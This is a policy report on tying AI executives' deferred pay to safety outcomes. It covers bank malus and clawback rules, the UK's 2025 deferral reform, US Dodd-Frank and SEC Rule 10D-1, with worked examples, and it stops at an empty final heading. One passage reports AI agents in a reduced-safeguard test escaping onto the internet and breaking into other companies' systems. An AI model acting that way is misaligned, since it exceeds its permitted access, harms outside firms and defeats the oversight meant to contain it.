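# Deferred pay, malus and clawback tied to safety outcomes for AI executives

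## What deferral, malus and clawback are, and why they are proposed for AI executives

Deferral, malus and clawback are ways of keeping an executive's pay at stake for years after the work that earned it. Deferral means awarding pay now but releasing it only after a set number of years. The award vests when it becomes the executive's property. Until then, the company can reduce or cancel it, which is called malus. After that, the company needs clawback, which means making the executive return pay that has vested or been paid out. Forfeiture means losing pay in either way, and a trigger is the event or finding that allows or requires it.

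Bank regulators adopted these tools after the 2008 financial crisis because bankers had collected large bonuses on business that later lost enormous sums. Under the AI proposals, executives whose company releases a dangerous model or ignores its own safety rules would lose part of what they gained from it.

### One award over five years

Suppose a company awards an executive a bonus of 100 for a successful year. It pays 40 immediately and defers the other 60, which vests in equal parts of 12 at the end of each of the next five years. Midway through the third of those years, the company discovers that a product the executive approved in the successful year had a dangerous fault from the start.

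| When | What happens | Executive has received | Not yet vested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the award | Company pays 40 and defers 60 | 40 | 60 |
| End of year 1 | 12 vests | 52 | 48 |
| End of year 2 | 12 vests | 64 | 36 |
| Middle of year 3 | The fault comes to light | 64 | 36 |
| Outcome with no forfeiture | The last three parts vest by the end of year 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Outcome with full malus | Company cancels 36 | 64 | 0 |
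| Outcome with full malus and full clawback | Company cancels 36 and executive returns 64 | 0 | 0 |

The amount at risk, meaning the part of an executive's pay or holdings that a forfeiture rule can reach, is therefore 36 if the rules provide only for malus and 100 if they also provide for clawback. Malus is much easier to carry out than clawback, because the company keeps what it still has rather than recovering money that the executive may have spent or paid tax on. But the amount that malus can reach shrinks over time. The company could have cancelled 60 if the fault had surfaced a month after the award, but nothing if it had surfaced in year six.

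The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, draws the same distinction between malus and clawback in its *Supplementary Guidance to the FSB Principles and Standards on Sound Compensation Practices* (2018), written for large banks and other financial firms. It adds another tool, in-year adjustment. If the executive was in line for another bonus at the end of year three, the company could award less of it or none. Regulators writing in 2009 often used "clawback" for cancelling unvested pay, which this report calls malus.

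### Bank bonuses and the 2009 principles

The official account of what went wrong with bankers' pay is the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), published in April 2009, the month the Forum became the Financial Stability Board. It compares two employees who bring in the same profit in a year. One is a trader who ends each day holding nothing, so the bank can lose money on his positions only during trading hours. The other puts long-term assets, such as loans, on the bank's books, earning large fees at the outset but exposing the bank to losses for as long as the assets last. Many banks' pay systems would have treated the two alike. If the loans then fail in year four, the second employee has already received the bonus, and the loss falls on the shareholders, or on taxpayers if the government has to rescue the bank.

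Bonuses also rose much more readily than they fell. In years when a whole firm lost money, most employees at most firms still received a significant portion of what they had earned in the boom. The Forum pointed out that this does more damage than a high fixed salary would. An employee who can lose pay for lagging behind colleagues, but who loses little when the firm does badly, has a reason to take risks that usually pay off but occasionally end in disaster. Paying people in shares had not solved the problem. Staff focused on getting the stock, and those below the top thought they could not affect its price. Many in the industry also thought the share price followed short-term results too closely.

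It is uncertain how much pay practices contributed to the crisis. The Forum cited surveys in which over 80 percent of market participants believed that pay practices had played a role, but these surveys measured opinion rather than causation. The Forum also said that few observers thought pay was the only cause.

Its nine principles put the board of directors, not the chief executive, in charge of the pay system. Pay for risk staff should not depend on the business they oversee. Payments should not become final over short periods when the risks run over long ones, and staff who leave the firm should not be paid early. The Forum also doubted that firms would do this voluntarily for long. A bank that deferred pay when its rivals did not would struggle to keep its staff, and a rival could cancel the effect of deferral by compensating recruits for the pay they forfeited on leaving.

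According to the Swiss National Bank's *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), leaders of the G20 countries endorsed the principles at their London summit that April. In September, the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009) added specific figures. Under these standards, senior executives and other material risk takers, the employees whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks, should have about 40 to 60 percent of their variable pay deferred, and the most senior people above 60 percent. Deferral should last at least three years, with vesting no faster than in equal yearly parts. More than half of variable pay should come in shares or similar instruments, and employees should promise not to insure or hedge against losing it. The invented award above, with 60 deferred over five years, fits these figures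 for all but the top managers. National authorities had to turn the standards into law to make them binding, and the rules that banks now follow are more detailed and in places stricter.

Regulators first worried about reckless lending and trading, but by 2018 they were also concerned with misconduct such as rigging interest-rate benchmarks and selling customers unsuitable products. In guidance that year, the Financial Stability Board cited an estimate of more than $320 billion in post-crisis fines and restitution at the 50 largest EU and US firms, and warned that such failures often take years to come to light. This wider scope matters for AI because it established that pay can be forfeited for harm to customers and outsiders as well as for bad loans.

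### Shares, options and safety frameworks

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No single legal threshold defines them. Anthropic proposed one to Congress in June 2026 that would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026).

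Technology companies pay their senior people largely in claims on shares. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once the holder meets certain conditions, usually staying in the job. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. If that price is 100 and the share rises to 150, the option is worth 50. If the share falls to 50, the option holder doesn't buy and loses nothing further, while someone who bought the share at 100 has lost half their money. This lopsided payoff is why the Financial Stability Forum cited evidence that ordinary options encourage too much risk-taking.

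The Forum explained why RSUs are not equivalent to a bank's deferral scheme, although both vest over several years. If the deferred 60 in the example had come as RSUs, an executive who kept the job after the fault emerged in year three would still receive the remaining shares on schedule. The only penalties would be a fall in the share price or dismissal. AI companies that pay in RSUs therefore have deferral without malus, which they could add to new awards through a clause in the award agreement.

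Such a clause might refer to the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published one by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies began as voluntary promises, but by August 2026 three US states had passed statutes on them, according to a blueprint for federal law by the policy group ARI (2026).

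### The argument for applying the tools to AI

AI executives plausibly face a timing problem similar to the bankers'. When a company releases a strong model, it gains customers and investor enthusiasm within weeks, and its executives' shares rise in value. If they hold the model back for more testing, they immediately lose out on those gains. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes how competition gives each developer a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer to slow down, because each fears that a rival will exploit its caution.

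Tsetis (2026), an investor in Anthropic and xAI, argues in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that AI leaders stand to make billions from their decisions "while risking nothing personally" if their mistakes endanger everyone else. This is overstated, since an executive with a large shareholding loses a great deal if a disaster sinks the company. But that executive loses little money from harms that fall on outsiders and barely affect the share price.

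One incident from July 2026 shows how that can happen. During an internal test with reduced safeguards, AI agents running on OpenAI's models got onto the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face did not sue but partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the larger ones. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions that nobody had noticed at the time, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

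Those discoveries are the best concrete evidence that AI failures can surface late, but the evidence is modest. The damage was contained, and the cases are little help in judging whether the usual delay is months or years, which anyone choosing a deferral period would need to know. Bank regulators, by contrast, could look back over loans that had already gone bad.

Friedman also argues that an AI system might help cause a disaster worse than Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion in damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. No AI company could pay for damage on that scale. A company can in effect lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to take more care to prevent losses beyond that amount, and neither do executives whose wealth depends on its shares. No executive's pay comes anywhere near those sums, so forfeiture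 would have to work as a deterrent rather than as compensation. It should therefore be triggered by lapses and near misses, because after a catastrophe there may be no company left to enforce it.

### Two doubts

AI safety has no agreed measure comparable to a bank's loan losses, and a company can manage safety badly for years without an accident. The lack of a measure is also a legal problem. The Forum warned in 2009 that courts might enforce forfeiture only where it is based on risk outcomes that others can observe and verify. It made an exception for employees who break company policy or commit fraud, and breaching a safety framework might fit that exception. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives a more general reason for scepticism. Discussing Tallarita's work on AI and corporate governance, it observes that executives' pay rewards them mainly for raising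 shareholder value. Attempts to make pay serve social or environmental goals have struggled.

The other doubt concerns founders, whose wealth is mostly in shares they already own. If a founder has vested shares worth 10,000 and a new award of 100, cancelling the award costs the founder about one percent of the total, while a release that raises the share price by two percent earns the founder twice as much. Malus would matter more to a hired executive whose wealth is mostly in unvested awards. To have much effect on founders, a rule would have to cover their existing holdings, which would be far more intrusive.

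### Who has proposed it

Explicit proposals to tie AI executives' pay to safety are few, and the nearest one concerns social media. A resolution before Meta's shareholders in May 2026 asked the board to assess the feasibility of linking senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact, a shareholder-advocacy firm, filed it on behalf of the investor Lisette Cooper, with 13 co-filers holding $800 million of Meta stock. In a statement on PR Newswire (2026), the filers contrast the request with Meta's new bonus plan, which is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each executive and pays in full only if the company reaches a market value of $9 trillion by 2031. They also argue that Meta already has usable measures of child safety, such as harassment reports and removals of underage accounts. Nobody has comparable measures of the chance that an AI model helps someone build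 a biological weapon. The filers also request only a study of performance pay, a much milder step than cancelling awards after a failure.

Shareholders at Alphabet, Google's parent, have raised AI and pay separately. In one resolution, reproduced in the investor network PRI's database entry *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, they asked for the board's audit committee to oversee AI. In another, listed by the investor coalition ICCR (2026), they asked for a shareholder vote on executive pay every year instead of every three years, but did not link pay to safety.

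On the forum LessWrong, the post *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* proposes the opposite remedy for the same conflict of interest. Nearly everyone at an AI company who might sound the alarm holds equity that would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the post proposes paying those people in cash. This is close to the bank principle about risk staff. One commenter relays the objection that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose money, though he favours cash himself. Another suggests "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turns out safely and greatly improves the world, but doesn't specify who would judge the outcome or when.

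A closer model is a civil penalty for bank executives, proposed by Logue and colleagues (2026) in the *Stanford Law Review*. It would strip pay from an executive whose negligence substantially increases the risk of a collapse, even if the bank does not fail. A rule for AI would also need to apply to increased risk alone if it is to work before a catastrophe happens.

Most of the debate about AI accountability concerns other remedies. Tsetis wants executives who knowingly release dangerous systems or hide problems to be personally liable, and leaves open whether that liability should be civil or criminal. Slabe wants a new corporate offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. If one frontier developer cannot pay, Friedman would make the others pay. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, reports growing interest in making companies liable for harm whether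 or not they were careless.

Pay is also missing from the commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company promised to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The promises are voluntary, but if the companies keep them, each will have an outside auditor and a board committee looking at safety. A forfeiture rule would need people in roughly those positions to decide whether a trigger had occurred.

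## How bank rules defer, reduce and reclaim bonuses

The UK turned the 2009 principles into some of the world's strictest deferral rules, then relaxed them in October 2025. Stephenson Harwood (2024), a law firm, described the earlier rules as going further than EU law or international norms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, shares oversight with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks treat customers and markets. Most of the binding text is now in the PRA rulebook's *Remuneration* part, which covers banks, building societies and some large investment firms.

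### Who counts as a material risk taker

A UK bank identifies its material risk takers mainly by their jobs. They include everyone on the board and in senior management, the heads of control functions such as compliance and internal audit, and the heads of business units that carry at least 2 percent of the bank's internal capital or form a core business line. The heads of legal affairs, information security and several other functions also count, as does anyone who can approve or veto very large loans or new products, including the voting members of the committee that decides on a new product. The new-product test would transfer easily to an AI company, where it would cover the people who decide whether to release a model.

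Until the reform, an award of £660,000 or more in a year made someone a material risk taker unless the regulators agreed to an exception. The PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), a supervisory statement on how it expects firms to apply the rules, now asks banks only to consider whether their top 0.3 percent of earners qualify and to record their reasons for leaving anyone out.

Many firms and people are exempt from the stricter rules. Small banks, those with assets of up to £4 billion, or up to £20 billion if their business is simple, do not have to defer bonuses or apply malus and clawback. Of the roughly 180 firms that the regulators expected the reform to affect, 150 were small. At a larger bank, a material risk taker is exempt from deferral if their total pay is no more than £660,000 and their bonus is no more than 33 percent of it. *CP16/24* (2024), the PRA and FCA's consultation paper on the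 reform, estimated that this more generous limit would exempt 29 percent of material risk takers, up from 21 percent.

### How much the bank holds back, and for how long

For everyone above those limits, the bank must defer at least 40 percent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and at least 60 percent of anything beyond it. Deferral lasts at least four years, and the deferred part may vest no faster than in equal yearly instalments, starting one year after the award.

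At least half of the whole bonus must come in shares or similar instruments. Where possible, some of these should be securities that lose value or convert into shares if the bank gets into trouble. The PRA expects staff to keep any shares they receive upfront for at least a year. They can sell deferred shares as soon as these vest.

These terms come from the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a joint policy statement that the FCA issued as PS25/15. The rules changed most for "higher-paid" senior managers, meaning people in formally designated roles, such as chief executive or chief risk officer, who earned over £500,000 or received more than 33 percent of their pay as bonus. The regulators first proposed cutting these managers' deferral period to five years, which some summaries still report, but the final rule cut it to four.

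| | Before the reform | Proposal of November 2024 | Since 16 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum deferral, higher-paid senior managers | 7 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| Minimum deferral, other material risk takers | 4 or 5 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| Earliest vesting for higher-paid senior managers | Year 3 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| Deferred share of a large bonus | 60% of the whole, from £500,000 | 60% of the whole, from £660,000 | 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest |
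| Further holding period for deferred shares | 6 to 12 months | None | None |

The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the cut as one from eight years to four. The eight years include seven years of deferral and the old holding period of up to a year. Banks could not apply malus to shares in the holding period because they had already vested. The holding period only stopped executives from selling the shares, which kept some of their money tied to the share price a little longer.

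Banks with calendar-year accounts had to adopt the new rules from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. They could apply the shorter deferral earlier, including to unvested bonuses from previous years. The consultation paper had ruled out such backdating. A bank could therefore release bonuses sooner than it had told staff to expect when it awarded them, and a future regulator or board could loosen a deferral scheme for AI executives in the same way.

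### A £2 million bonus under the old and new rules

Suppose a bank awards its chief executive a bonus of £2 million and defers no more than it must. Under the rules that PRA (2025) replaced, the bank deferred 60 percent of the bonus, or £1.2 million. None of this could vest until the end of year three. It could then vest in five equal parts of £240,000, one at the end of each year from year three to year seven.

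Under the new rules, the bank defers 40 percent of £660,000, which is £264,000, plus 60 percent of the remaining £1.34 million, which is £804,000. The total of £1,068,000 vests in four parts of £267,000 at the end of years one to four. The table leaves out changes in the share price.

| When the failure surfaces | Unvested, old rules | Unvested, new rules | Vested or paid, old rules | Vested or paid, new rules |
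|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of year 2 | £1,200,000 | £801,000 | £800,000 | £1,199,000 |
| Middle of year 4 | £960,000 | £267,000 | £1,040,000 | £1,733,000 |
| Middle of year 6 | £480,000 | £0 | £1,520,000 | £2,000,000 |

Of these three dates, the gap is widest in year four, when malus could once apply to 48 percent of the bonus and can now apply to 13 percent. By year six, malus cannot apply to any of it.

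The clawback period is still at least seven years from the award, and it continues after the executive leaves the bank. If the bank or a regulator has opened an investigation before the seven years end, the bank can extend the period for a senior manager to at least ten years. The full £2 million is therefore formally at risk in year six under both sets of rules, but the bank would now have to recover all of it from the executive, whereas before it could have cancelled almost a quarter.

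The reform also lets banks pay more of the bonus in cash upfront. Banks used to split both the upfront and the deferred portions equally between cash and shares, so the executive received £400,000 in cash immediately. A bank can now pay the entire upfront portion of £932,000 in cash, because the required £1 million in shares fits inside the deferred portion. The regulators defend this by arguing that deferred shares respond more to the bank's performance than deferred cash does. That is true of the deferred portion, but the executive also receives more than twice as much upfront cash, which a later fall in the share price cannot reduce.

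An executive who stays at the bank has more to lose than the table suggests, because the PRA allows banks to cut unvested pay from years unrelated to the failure. If a chief executive had received the same £2 million bonus every year for many years, the unvested parts of those bonuses would total £2.67 million halfway through any year, down from £6 million under the old rules. The bank could therefore still apply malus when an old failure came to light, but to less than half as much pay as before. An executive who had left more than four years earlier would have no unvested pay.

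### What the triggers say

The rulebook sets minimum triggers, and each bank must add specific criteria of its own. For people subject to the full rules, the minimum triggers are these:

| Wording in the PRA's rules | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| "reasonable evidence of employee misbehaviour or material error" | Yes | Yes |
| The firm or business unit suffers a "material downturn in its financial performance" | Yes | No |
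| The firm or business unit suffers a "material failure of risk management" | Yes | Yes |

Poor results can reduce an executive's unvested pay but are not grounds for taking back money already paid. The bank's own criteria must also cover an employee who "participated in or was responsible for conduct which resulted in significant losses", or who fell short of the standards of fitness and propriety.

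The two remedies have different legal force. A bank "should" reduce unvested pay when a trigger occurs, and failing to do so counts as evidence that it broke a broader duty to let bonuses vest only when performance justifies them. For clawback, a bank "must make all reasonable efforts" to recover an appropriate amount. The bank has to weigh how close the person was to the failure and how responsible they were, so they don't automatically lose the whole bonus under either remedy.

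The rules do not define "material". Some respondents to the consultation asked for clearer guidance on when a bank should cut pay, but the PRA refused, arguing that banks' businesses differ too much and that a fixed threshold would restrict their discretion. The vagueness lets a bank respond to failures that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. But it also leaves the bank to judge whether its own failure was serious, and a board that wants to avoid bad publicity has a reason to decide that it was not.

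The risk-management trigger does not depend on financial loss. In an example from the regulators' consultation paper, staff exceed the bank's risk limits, but the bank hedges the position and loses nothing. The bank should still consider cutting their pay. This matters for AI, where near misses would need to lead to forfeiture. If a company released a model without the tests promised in its safety framework, that would be a failure of risk management in the banking sense even if nobody came to harm. Someone would still have to judge whether the failure was "material".

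Once a case opens, the bank should freeze the vesting of all awards to the people under investigation until it has reached a decision and told them. The pay committee should receive a review of who was responsible and an analysis of the causes, and those people must have a chance to give their side. The PRA expects the bank to consider fines, losses, harm to customers, damage to its reputation and disruption to its services when it sets the size of a cut. If the full impact emerges only later, the bank should adjust the cut.

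### Executives who change employer

UK rules address the Financial Stability Forum's worry that rival banks would compensate recruits for forfeited pay. If a bank replaces a bonus that a recruit forfeited at another bank, the replacement must have deferral and clawback periods at least as long as those remaining on the original. The recruit's new contract must also allow for cuts to the replacement if the old employer later decides it would have cut the original.

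If an executive's old employer discovers a failure two years after the executive has moved, it must give the executive its reasons and hear any objections. It must then send the new employer a notice stating the amount to be cut or recovered. The new employer has no say in the decision and must reduce the replacement award by that amount or make all reasonable efforts to recover it.

The arrangement works because both banks answer to the same regulator. It does not apply to small banks or to a technology company that hires a banker. If only one frontier developer adopted malus, a competitor could hire its executives and replace any pay they lost.

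### Cutting the pay of the people in charge

The PRA has long expected banks to look beyond the employees who directly caused a failure. Its supervisory statement also covers people who knew of the problem, or should have known, and did not act. It covers senior staff who set the bank's culture and strategy, and those in control functions who should have caught the problem.

PRA staff looked at risk events that had led a bank to apply malus to some employees, and in 80 percent of them no senior manager lost any pay. A rate that high is hard to reconcile with a system meant to hold leaders accountable for how they manage risk. Some of the banks' decisions may still have been right, because some failures are confined to one desk or team.

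The regulators responded in the 2025 reform by making part of the expectation a rule. A bank's criteria must now cover cases where it is reasonable to hold someone responsible "by virtue of their role or seniority" for the event or for weaknesses that contributed to it. When the criteria are met, the bank must consider an adjustment. One respondent asked the PRA to remove the word "seniority", but the PRA kept it. A companion rule requires banks to consider how senior managers perform in their own areas when setting their bonuses, including how they deal with problems supervisors have raised.

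The rule only requires a bank to consider a cut, so a bank complies if it examines the case properly and decides to leave the chief executive's bonus unchanged. It is too early to know whether the rule has changed anything, because it applies only to performance years that began after 16 October 2025. For most banks, the first bonuses affected are those for 2026, which they will generally not award until early 2027.

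### Why the regulators shortened deferral

The UK's deferral period for bonuses was initially three years. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that problems can take far longer to appear, and recommended that regulators require banks to defer a substantial part of pay for up to ten years. In 2015 the PRA chose seven years for senior managers, partly because it judged from the length of a typical business cycle that the results of risky decisions would emerge within five to seven years.

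The case for reversing course rested partly on recruitment. Banks complained that long deferral made it hard to hire from abroad and from other sectors, including technology, and the government agreed. *More risk, more reward*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, quotes the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, saying that pay rules had made the UK "an international outlier on deferral arrangements". The regulators estimated that the whole industry would save only about £55 million in compliance costs over ten years, so most of the expected benefit was in recruitment and growth, which they did not try to quantify.

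The regulators also defended shorter deferral on safety grounds. A bank that makes staff wait longer for bonuses may have to compensate them with higher salaries, which are not subject to malus or clawback. The regulators cited a 2022 Bank of England staff paper by Sakalauskaite and Harris, which linked longer deferral to a larger share of fixed pay. On this reasoning, shorter deferral could leave more of an executive's total pay at risk, because banks would shift money back into bonuses. It is uncertain whether they will, and the reform does not require them to.

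The most concrete evidence is the PRA's internal analysis of how long adverse outcomes took to surface after the decisions that led to them. About 70 percent surfaced within four years, but less than half within three. The regulators took this as support for a four-year minimum and rejected one respondent's suggestion of three years because of it.

The figures support a four-year deferral less strongly than they appear to, because the bonus vests in stages. More than 20 percent of the adverse outcomes surfaced in the fourth year, when only a quarter of a deferred bonus may be left to cancel. Banks award a bonus after the year it rewards, which gives them a few more months to cancel it, but this makes little difference. The percentages also count all events equally, whatever their size. If the failures that take longest to surface are also the most expensive, deferral misses more than 30 percent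 of the harm.

The panel of outside advisers that reviewed the regulators' cost-benefit analysis pointed out that an early draft covered the 70 percent but not the other 30 percent. The regulators replied that banks can freeze vesting once an investigation starts, cut awards from other years, and use clawback. Freezing helps only if someone discovers the problem before the pay vests, and cutting other awards helps only if the executive still has some. For a retired executive, the regulators' answer therefore depends on clawback.

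The decision to use the same deferral period for everyone is the hardest part to defend. In November 2024, the regulators wrote that keeping a longer period for senior managers was "crucial" to the link between seniority and accountability. Less than a year later they dropped the longer period, saying that a single period was simpler and that clawback and other accountability rules would be enough. Jeremy Irving of the law firm Browne Jacobson, quoted in Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods*, said the regulators had acted "under longstanding and considerable pressure from successive governments". Several respondents to the consultation supported shorter deferral, though one warned that it should not encourage a culture of risk-taking at odds with a bank's long-term health.

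### The EU and the United States

EU rules come from the same international principles and set a minimum deferral of four years. The UK applied these rules while it was a member state, and the version it adopted from EU law required five years for the top management of significant banks until the PRA deleted it in the 2025 reform. European guidelines also call for a holding period of 6 to 12 months on deferred shares and bar banks from paying dividends on them before they vest.

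The EU also caps a material risk taker's variable pay at the level of their fixed pay, or twice that if shareholders consent. The UK removed its version of the cap from 31 October 2023, as JD Supra reported. British regulators had opposed the cap from the start because banks can get around it by raising salaries, which leaves less pay to forfeit. Anyone designing pay rules for AI executives would face the same tension between limiting how much they earn and keeping a large part of it at risk.

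The United States has no equivalent rule in force, although Congress ordered one in 2010. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the crisis, directs six federal agencies to prohibit incentive pay that encourages excessive risk-taking at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies must act jointly (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), so any one of them can hold up the rule by declining to take part.

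The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and received more than 10,000 comments. They proposed a revised rule in 2016 but never finished it, and another effort in 2019 produced no rule, according to bankregblog's *The Third Attempt at Section 956*. In May 2024, four of the six agencies proposed the 2016 text again. The Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, did not join them.

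That attempt has also stalled. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four, withdrew from the proposal in March 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). In September, The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) noted that the rule had moved to the long-term part of the federal regulatory agenda. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, has urged all six agencies to finish the rule as soon as practicable. It took up the question after Silicon Valley Bank failed, at the request of a senior member of the House, according to American Banker's *GAO*. All six agreed with the recommendation, but in March 2026 Federal Reserve officials told the auditors that they had no updates.

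## How the SEC clawback rule works and what it leaves out

Executives of public companies in every industry can lose pay under two federal provisions. Both apply only after a restatement, a formal correction of published accounts. Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, applies only if misconduct led to the restatement. Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in October 2022, applies whether or not anyone was at fault.

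### Section 304 and misconduct

Section 304 covers only the chief executive and the chief financial officer. If misconduct forces the company to restate its accounts, both must repay every bonus, other incentive payment and equity award they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty figures. They must also give up any profit they made from selling the company's securities in those 12 months.

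Federal appeals courts have held that shareholders cannot sue under section 304, so it is enforced only when the SEC chooses to bring a case. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the appeals court for the western states held that the rule applies even if the executive did not commit the misconduct. A chief executive can therefore lose a year's bonus and shares because a subordinate falsified the accounts. But the SEC still has to prove that somebody committed misconduct.

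### Rule 10D-1 and honest mistakes

Congress dropped the misconduct condition in section 954 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that also ordered the unfinished rule for bankers. The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), which adopted Rule 10D-1, quotes a Senate committee's view that it is unfair to shareholders for executives to keep pay they received by mistake, and that shareholders should not need expensive lawsuits to recover it. On that view, fault is irrelevant because the money was never the executive's. The SEC also expected the rule to deter accounting errors, because executives have more reason to prevent them if they cannot keep the resulting pay.

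The SEC requires stock exchanges to refuse to list any company that lacks a suitable recovery policy or fails to follow it, but it does not collect the money itself. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq gave companies until 1 December 2023 to adopt a policy (Trotter, 2025, *Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful?*). Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are listed on Nasdaq, so they must have one. The rule applies to a private AI company only once it lists, and it does not cover anything executives received before then.

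The company must recover excess pay from the three completed fiscal years before the date it was required to prepare the restatement. That date is when the board concluded, or reasonably should have concluded, that the accounts needed restating, or when a court or regulator ordered it, whichever came first, so the company can't shorten the period by delaying the announcement. Pay counts as received in the year the executive meets the financial target, even if the company pays it later or the executive must stay longer for it to vest. What the SEC calls clawback therefore includes some of what this report calls malus.

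The SEC rule's three-year clawback period is much shorter than the seven-year minimum for UK banks. The rule also exempts pay that executives received before 2 October 2023, so a company with calendar-year accounts will not have three full years of covered pay until the end of 2026.

The rule covers executive officers, meaning the president, the chief financial officer, the chief accounting officer, any vice-president in charge of a principal business unit or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. It applies to people who held such a post at any time during the period over which the company measured their performance, even if they have since left. It does not cover other employees. The head of an AI subsidiary, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, is covered only if they help make policy for the parent company. The UK bank rules also cover people at lower levels who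 approve new products.

Incentive-based compensation is executive pay that is granted, earned or vested at least partly because the company reached a financial reporting measure. These measures include revenue, profit and anything else derived from the accounts. The SEC also counts share price and total shareholder return, which is the change in share price plus dividends.

The company recovers the difference between what it paid the executive and what it would have paid on the corrected figures, calculated before tax. If the award depended on the share price, the company can't recalculate it directly, because nobody knows what the shares would have traded at with accurate accounts. The company must then make a reasonable estimate and give the exchange its documentation.

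The company can give up recovery only if its independent directors decide that recovery is impracticable for one of three reasons. The first is that paying outsiders to recover the money would cost more than the money itself, though the company must make a reasonable attempt to recover it before relying on this reason. The second is that recovery would break a law that the company's foreign home country adopted before 28 November 2022. The third is that recovery would make a pension plan lose its favourable tax status. An executive's innocence or hardship does not justify an exception, whereas a UK bank would take individual responsibility into account.

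### A $5 million bonus after a restatement

Suppose a listed AI company with calendar-year accounts pays its chief executive a bonus of $1 million for every $100 million of operating profit above $500 million. In February 2026 it reports an operating profit of $1 billion for 2025 and pays her $5 million. In January 2027 the board concludes that the company left a $200 million cost out of the 2025 accounts. The correct profit was $800 million, and the correct bonus $3 million.

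The restatement date falls in 2027, so the rule covers the three completed years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The bonus counts as received in 2025, so the company must recover the $2 million excess. If she paid 40 percent tax on the bonus, she kept only $1.2 million of that excess, but she still owes the company the full $2 million and has to deal with the tax herself.

Suppose also that in the 12 months after the February announcement she received shares worth $10 million from RSUs that vested with time, and made a $20 million profit selling shares she had held for years. The next table shows what she would have to return under each provision.

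| What she received | Under Rule 10D-1 | Under section 304, if misconduct caused the error |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of $5 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Shares worth $10 million from time-vested RSUs | $0 | $10 million |
| Profit of $20 million on share sales | $0 | $20 million |
| Total | $2 million | $35 million |

Rule 10D-1 is far easier to trigger, but the older Section 304 can cost an executive more than 17 times as much. Section 304 also suits founders better because it reaches profits from selling shares. But it covers only the CEO and CFO for 12 months, and the SEC must prove misconduct.

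### Four kinds of award

The definition of incentive-based compensation excludes much of what technology companies pay.

| Award | Covered by Rule 10D-1? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| RSU that vests with time | Normally no | The company granted it because the executive met a financial target |
| RSU that also needs a stock market listing | Normally no | The listing must reach a minimum share price or valuation |
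| Award that depends on the company's market value | Yes | Nothing, once the company is listed |
| Cash bonus for meeting safety goals | Normally no | Profit or another financial measure sets the size of the bonus pool |

An executive earns a time-vested RSU by staying in the job, so no financial measure is involved. The same is true of ordinary stock options that vest with time, even though section 954 mentions stock options by name. False accounts can inflate the share price and therefore the value of both awards, but if the executive sells before the correction, the company cannot recover the gain under Rule 10D-1.

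Private technology companies often grant share awards that vest only if the executive stays for an agreed time and the company lists its shares or is sold. This keeps employees from owing tax on shares they cannot sell. The clawback rule covers pay tied to financial reporting measures, and the SEC treats milestones comparable to a listing, such as completing a merger, as strategic goals instead. The rule can apply if the award requires a listing at, say, $50 a share or more, because share price is a financial reporting measure. Even then, an executive could argue that she met the condition when the company fixed its offer price, before the shares were listed and the rule applied.

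Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so the rule covers the third award. Meta's new bonus plan works this way. The three-year period for such an award begins with the year the company reaches the target, which may be long after the decisions that raised the share price.

The fourth award, $1 million for completing the company's planned safety tests, falls outside Rule 10D-1. If the company later learns that an executive faked the results, the rule does not require it to recover the money, so the company would have to rely on the bonus contract or sue for fraud. If the bonus also depends on revenue, the rule applies, but it requires recovery only for errors in the revenue figure.

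### How a safety lapse could reach the accounts

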